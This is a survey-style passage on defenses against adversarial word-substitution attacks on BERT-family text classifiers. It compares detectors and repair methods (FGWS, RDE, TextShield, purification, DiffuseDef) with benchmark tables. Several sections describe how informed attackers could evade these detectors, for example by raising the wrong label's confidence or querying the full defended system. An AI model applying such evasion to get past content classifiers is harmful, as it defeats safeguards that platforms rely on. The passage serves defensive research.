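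The table gives results for RoBERTa. DISP, an earlier detector, uses two BERT models, one to find altered words and one to guess the originals.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after FGWS | Attacks flagged, FGWS | Attacks flagged, DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 66.2% |
| IMDB, genetic | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 70.4% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 59.6% |
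| SST-2, genetic | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 57.2% |

False positive rates were between 9% and 12% for both detectors. FGWS needs only one extra run of the classifier. Applying its word swaps to every unaltered text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2, so an operator could skip the flagging step and classify every text after the swaps.

An attacker who knew about FGWS could limit replacements to words as common as the originals. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues found that this left the attacks with fewer candidates and made them much less successful. They didn't report how many of the remaining attacks FGWS caught, so its strength against an informed attacker is unknown.

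### Robust density estimation: improbable features

Yoo and colleagues' detector, robust density estimation (RDE), uses the vector that represents the whole text just before the classifier's output layer, rather than the words themselves. In BERT this vector has 768 numbers, called features. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the altered text's features tend to be near the boundary between classes, where few ordinary texts lie.

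1. Run 8,000 training texts through the classifier and record their features.
2. Compress each vector to 100 numbers with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the patterns that vary most across texts, including curved ones.
3. For each class, fit a multidimensional bell curve with center $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a table that describes how far the features spread in each direction. Use only the most compact group of slightly more than half the texts, so that outliers don't distort the fit.
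4. For a new text with compressed features $z$, use the bell curve of the predicted class to compute how probable $z$ is, and flag the text if the probability is too low.

The probability in step 4 falls as this squared distance grows:

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

Suppose there are only two features, and the texts of one class have a standard deviation of 3 along the first and 1 along the second. A text 3 units from the center along the first feature has $d^2 = 1$, while one the same distance away along the second has $d^2 = 9$ and is about 55 times less probable.

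BERT's original features need compression because they barely vary in some directions. The distance formula divides by the variance, so a tiny error in estimating a very small variance can change the distance enormously. For BERT on SST-2, a bell curve fitted to the original features detected 33.3% of the texts altered by TextFooler, at a 10% false positive rate. Compressing the features raised this to 61.3%, and also leaving out the outliers raised it to 66.1%.

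Fitting RDE takes about 25 seconds and requires no altered texts. FGWS, by contrast, needs some altered texts for tuning its frequency threshold.

### The 2022 detection benchmark

Yoo and colleagues also published a collection of altered texts for comparing detectors. It covers IMDB, AG News, SST-2 and Yelp reviews, and four classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa, a CNN and an LSTM. The attacks are TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a version of TextFooler that uses the tighter similarity thresholds of Morris and colleagues.

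The detectors were tested on BERT and RoBERTa, with roughly equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. The next table gives the results for BERT. The first detector listed flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns low probability.

| Dataset and attack | GPT-2, attacks flagged | FGWS, attacks flagged | RDE, attacks flagged | FGWS, AUC | RDE, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 48.7% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 87.1% | 97.7% |
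| IMDB, PWWS | 37.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.2% |
| IMDB, BAE | 27.0% | 62.1% | 93.8% | 70.9% | 96.9% |
| IMDB, strict TextFooler | 24.5% | 72.6% | 98.8% | 78.4% | 98.7% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 75.7% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 96.9% |
| AG News, PWWS | 70.8% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| AG News, BAE | 31.2% | 64.3% | 96.6% | 71.3% | 96.9% |
| AG News, strict TextFooler | 32.8% | 63.8% | 98.2% | 71.9% | 97.5% |
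| SST-2, TextFooler | 31.7% | 60.8% | 66.1% | 73.6% | 87.7% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 29.2% | 79.9% | 54.3% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| SST-2, BAE | 22.2% | 34.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% | 81.0% |

RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The exception was PWWS against BERT on SST-2, where FGWS was 0.1 points ahead. FGWS did best against PWWS, which also takes its replacement words from WordNet, and worst against BAE and strict TextFooler, which use rare replacements less often.

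Detection was much less reliable on SST-2's short sentences, where RDE missed between a third and a half of the attacks on BERT. Even an unaltered short sentence may give the classifier weak evidence and lie close to the decision boundary.

Yoo and colleagues also tried two harder conditions. In the first, the number of altered texts depended on how often the attack succeeded. Strict TextFooler succeeds on only 11% of IMDB reviews, so about one text in ten was altered. RDE still flagged 98.8% of the attacks, but its F1 score dropped from 95.0% to 73.7%, which implies that about four in ten of its alarms were false. On AG News, where the attack succeeded even less often, F1 fell to 47.4%, implying that about two thirds of the alarms were false.

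The second condition included altered texts that had failed to fool the classifier. RDE's AUC changed little for TextFooler and PWWS, which rarely fail, but dropped sharply for BAE and strict TextFooler. Missing a failed attack doesn't affect the label, but it matters to a company that wants to exclude attackers' reviews from its count.

### An attacker who knows about RDE

In all these tests, the attack ran against the classifier alone, without feedback from the detector. Yoo and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows that RDE looks for texts near the boundary, and so keeps replacing words until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label. The table gives AUC on IMDB.

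| Attack and model | FGWS, ordinary | FGWS, informed | RDE, ordinary | RDE, informed | RDE, informed, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 87.1% | 87.9% | 97.7% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 88.0% | 90.5% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| PWWS, BERT | 90.8% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 93.6% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

RDE lost 3 to 6 points, while FGWS improved slightly, probably because a longer attack leaves more rare words in the text. For the adjustment in the last column, Yoo and colleagues briefly retrained the classifier on 80 ordinary altered texts to make it less certain about them. This recovered part of the loss without lowering the classifier's accuracy.

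RDE's developers expect an attacker with full access to the model to evade RDE easily by searching for texts that it rates as probable. They approximated such an attacker by requiring altered texts to make the classifier 99% confident in the wrong label. These texts did evade RDE, but they contained more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning, so a reader or another kind of detector might notice them. The developers didn't test an attack on RDE's own score, which might do less damage to the text.

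### TextShield: detecting and correcting by saliency

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, combined a detector with a corrector. Both use saliency, a measure of how strongly each word affects the prediction. In its simplest form, the saliency of word $i$ is the gradient of the classifier's confidence in its predicted label $y$ with respect to the word's embedding $w_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{\partial F_y(X)}{\partial w_i}$$

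Attackers look for the words that affect the prediction most, so Shen and colleagues expected an attack to leave a recognizable pattern of saliency.

1. Classify the text and compute four kinds of saliency for each word. One is the plain gradient. The second keeps only its positive part. The third compares the text with a neutral input, and the fourth adds up gradients along a path from a blank embedding to the word's own.
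2. Feed each of the four saliency sequences to a small LSTM trained to recognize altered texts, and combine the four results into one decision.
3. If the text looks unaltered, keep the classifier's label.
4. Otherwise, replace the words with high plain-gradient saliency by their most frequent synonyms, and classify the text again.

The cutoff in step 4 worked best at 40% of the way from the lowest saliency in the text to the highest. If saliencies range from 0.1 to 0.6, the corrector replaces every word with a saliency above 0.3.

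The table gives the accuracy of BERT with and without TextShield.

| Dataset | Clean, BERT | Clean, TextShield | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, TextShield | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3% | 88.3% | 28.0% | 86.5% | 40.7% | 88.6% |
| AG News | 94.6% | 94.0% | 45.5% | 89.5% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Yahoo | 77.7% | 76.0% | 10.0% | 64.5% | 34.3% | 69.0% |

For these tests, Shen and colleagues trained the detector on attacks other than the one they were testing, though all the attacks replaced words with similar words. The exception was BERT-Attack, whose texts they included in the training data. Even so, accuracy under that attack was only about 64% on each dataset, far below the IMDB and AG News scores under the other attacks.

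The high scores probably overstate TextShield's robustness, because Shen and colleagues appear to have created the altered texts in advance by attacking the undefended classifier. TextShield's accuracy on IMDB was 90.5% under a genetic attack, higher than its 88.3% on unaltered reviews. An attack run directly against TextShield on the same reviews couldn't have raised its accuracy. Shen and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knew about TextShield. Such an attacker could query the whole system and keep only swaps that survive both detection and correction.

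BERT takes 20 to 30 milliseconds to classify a batch of eight texts. With TextShield, the time rises to between 80 and 90 milliseconds, mostly because of the saliency calculations.

### A 2025 retest of three detectors

Shen and colleagues reported better detection scores for their method than for FGWS and another detector, WDR, but they took the scores for those two detectors from earlier papers. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, ran FGWS, WDR and a third detector, UAPAD, on the same texts. WDR removes words one at a time and examines how the classifier's logits change. UAPAD adds a fixed adversarial shift to the embeddings and flags the text if its label changes, since altered texts tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundary.

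Half of the test texts had been altered by ordinary PWWS attacks and half were unaltered. The table gives the share that each detector labeled correctly. Each range covers three or four classifiers.

| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92–94% | 89–92% | 91–94% |
| IMDB | 80–88% | 82–91% | 70–77% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 56–77% | 82–84% | 79–81% |
| SST-2 | 64–81% | 63–82% | 69–83% |

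FGWS performed well for the oldest and simplest of the three detectors, although it is best suited to detecting PWWS attacks. Every detector had its lowest SST-2 score on DistilBERT, which classified only 56% of unaltered sentences correctly. A classifier that is nearly guessing provides little useful information to a detector that relies on its responses.

Rusert also found that attackers can turn detectors into a source of false alarms, and proposed checking the classifier's confidence before accepting an alarm.

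### TCAB: identifying the attack

A defender may also want to know which attack produced a text. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, reason that many attackers will use public software instead of writing their own, so their texts may show signs of a known method. Identifying that method could help a website link abusive posts to the same source.

The Text Classification Attack Benchmark (TCAB) contains 1,504,607 successful attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers trained on three sentiment datasets and three datasets of abusive comments. Asthana and colleagues generated the attacks with twelve methods, some of which change characters instead of whole words. On the abuse datasets, they altered only comments that the model had correctly labeled abusive, since attackers rarely want a harmless comment to look abusive.

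They also built a baseline detector that combines a fine-tuned BERT with hand-chosen features, such as punctuation, the wording's probability under a language model, and the target classifier's gradients. On average, it distinguished altered from unaltered texts with 91.7% accuracy. It chose the correct label, either a specific attack or no attack, 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing among the twelve options. The detector was trained on the same attack methods used to test it, so these figures don't show how well it would detect a new one.

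TCAB also reports how often altered texts keep their labels. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts, and 67.6% kept their original label. The share was about 81% for abusive comments but only about half for sentiment. In one case, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which is a positive statement.

The sentiment figure is somewhat harsh because it counts a positive or negative text's label as changed if the median rating was neutral. Shen and colleagues examined 200 texts from each of four attacks and judged that at least 93% kept their labels.

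Disagreement over whether word substitutions preserve meaning matters more for repair than for detection. A detector is right to flag an altered text whether or not its meaning has changed. But tests count a repair method as correct when it restores the original label, even when the change in meaning has made that label wrong.

### Text purification: masking and refilling words

FGWS and TextShield repair a text by replacing specific words. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) describes a method that replaces words at random, without first checking whether the text seems altered.

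1. Make ten copies of the text. In each, hide random words and insert extra blanks at random places.
2. Fill in all the blanks with a language model such as BERT.
3. Classify the ten refilled copies and average their probabilities.

RanMASK also hides random words, but it classifies the copies without filling the blanks. In the full version of purification, one model fills the blanks and classifies the result. Li, Song and Qiu trained that model for both tasks with adversarial embedding shifts like those in FreeLB.

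The table gives accuracy on IMDB. The number after each attack is how many candidate replacements the attacker could try for each word.

| Defense and model | Clean | TextFooler, 12 | BERT-Attack, 12 | TextFooler, 50 | BERT-Attack, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, BERT | 94.1% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| FreeLB, BERT | 96.0% | 30.2% | 30.4% | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| FreeLB++, BERT | 93.2% | – | – | 45.3% | 39.9% |
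| RanMASK, RoBERTa | 93.0% | – | – | 23.7% | 26.8% |
| Purification, BERT | 93.0% | 81.5% | 76.7% | 51.0% | 44.5% |
| Purification, RoBERTa | 96.1% | 84.2% | 82.0% | 54.3% | 52.2% |

With BERT, purification beats FreeLB++ by 5 to 6 points, but the true difference may be larger because the FreeLB++ scores are identical to those in the 2021 benchmark, which set tighter limits on the attacker. When Li, Song and Qiu tested FreeLB themselves, its accuracy under TextFooler was 7.3%, compared with 29.4% in the benchmark.

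Purification did less well on AG News. With BERT, it raised accuracy from 19.4% to 34.9% under TextFooler with 50 candidates, and from 14.1% to 22.5% under BERT-Attack with 48. This may be because a short news item gives the language model less context for guessing a hidden word.

The refilled texts are often not close to the originals. In a published example, TextFooler replaced so many words in a review that it was hard to read, and most of the substitutes remained after refilling. The classifier still gave the right label to each refilled copy shown. Its training and the averaging therefore seem to matter as much as recovering the original words.

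Li, Song and Qiu compared ten copies with one on 100 IMDB reviews attacked by TextFooler with 12 candidates. Undefended BERT had 10% accuracy under this attack.

| Version | Ten copies | One copy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models fill and classify | 72% | 20% |
| One model does both | 76% | 45% |
| One model does both, trained with embedding shifts | 86% | 63% |

The single-copy scores may understate how much refilling helps. With separate models, one random refill lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 94% to 87%. An attack stops at the first wrong label, so after many queries it will often stop at a text that the system mislabeled because of an unlucky refill. Averaging ten copies makes such errors rarer.

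Using more than ten copies didn't improve purification further. Li, Song and Qiu suggest this is because smoother scores make it easier for the attacker to compare candidate words. They ran only standard attacks, so it is unknown how well purification would work against an attacker who averaged repeated queries. They give no running times, but ten copies require about ten passes to fill the blanks and ten more to classify the results, compared with one pass for FreeLB++.

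### DiffuseDef: denoising the internal vectors

Li and colleagues, who also reran the 2021 benchmark, designed DiffuseDef, a repair method that never changes the words. It adds one layer between BERT's last layer and the output layer. The idea comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

To train the new layer, they froze the rest of the model and added random noise $\epsilon$ to the internal vectors $h$ of unaltered texts:

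$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as the step $t$ increases, so later steps contain more noise. The layer learns to use $h_t$ and $t$ to predict the noise. To classify a text, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of its internal vectors, adds a little noise to each, removes the predicted noise in five steps, and averages the results.

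The table compares DiffuseDef with other defenses under the 2021 benchmark's limits, with results averaged over five training runs with BERT. ATINTER uses a language model to rewrite the text before classification, and RMLM combines denoising with detection.

| Method | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
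| FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 44.6% | 94.3% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| RSMI | 94.3% | 52.6% | 55.4% | 90.9% | 60.0% | 51.1% |
| RMLM | 94.3% | 45.6% | 54.1% | 93.6% | 48.8% | 47.1% |
| ATINTER | 94.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 39.0% |
| DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 94.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 94.4% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| DiffuseDef on RSMI | 93.8% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 90.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% |

DiffuseDef added 30 to 43 points to FreeLB++ in these tests, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On QNLI, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 45.6% to 66.7%. The comparison doesn't include RanMASK's accuracy, but in the original benchmark, which had the same limits, RanMASK scored 37.9% under TextFooler on AG News and 22.0% on IMDB.

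It is unclear how much of the gain comes from repair. The new layer learned to remove random noise, and its training included no word swaps. It reduced the distance between the internal vectors of original and altered texts by only about 15% for FreeLB++ and 11% for RSMI. Yet on AG News, DiffuseDef reached 80.3% accuracy under TextFooler even without adversarial training, while ordinary BERT kept 10.2%. Li and colleagues note that random internal vectors make the scores uncertain and the important words harder to find. Queries per text rose accordingly, from 426 to 877 on AG News and from 784 to 3,174 on IMDB.

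DiffuseDef also improved accuracy considerably under two attacks that use the model's gradients. On IMDB, DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ kept 50.3% accuracy under T-PGD and 28.2% under SemAttack, compared with 15.5% and 3.4% for FreeLB++ alone. The combined defense was still far less accurate than under attacks that rely on scores, where it kept 82% to 84%.

Neither gradient attack was designed for DiffuseDef, and Li and colleagues list attacks tailored to it as a possible risk. The two methods that weakened AdvFooler, averaging repeated queries and attacking a noise-free copy first, would be obvious tests.

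DiffuseDef requires less computation than methods that run the whole classifier on every copy, because only the added layer processes the ten copies. The table gives the computation needed to classify one text of 256 word fragments, as a multiple of ordinary BERT's.

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 1.0 |
| RSMI | 2.0 |
| DiffuseDef, one denoising step | 2.1 |
| DiffuseDef, five denoising steps | 5.8 |
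| RanMASK or SAFER, ten copies | 10.0 |

The main results used five steps. Li and colleagues found that accuracy under attack stayed about the same when they varied the number of steps on the averaged version, so one step may be enough. Training the added layer takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but building on FreeLB++ requires training that model first, which took 10.5 times as long.
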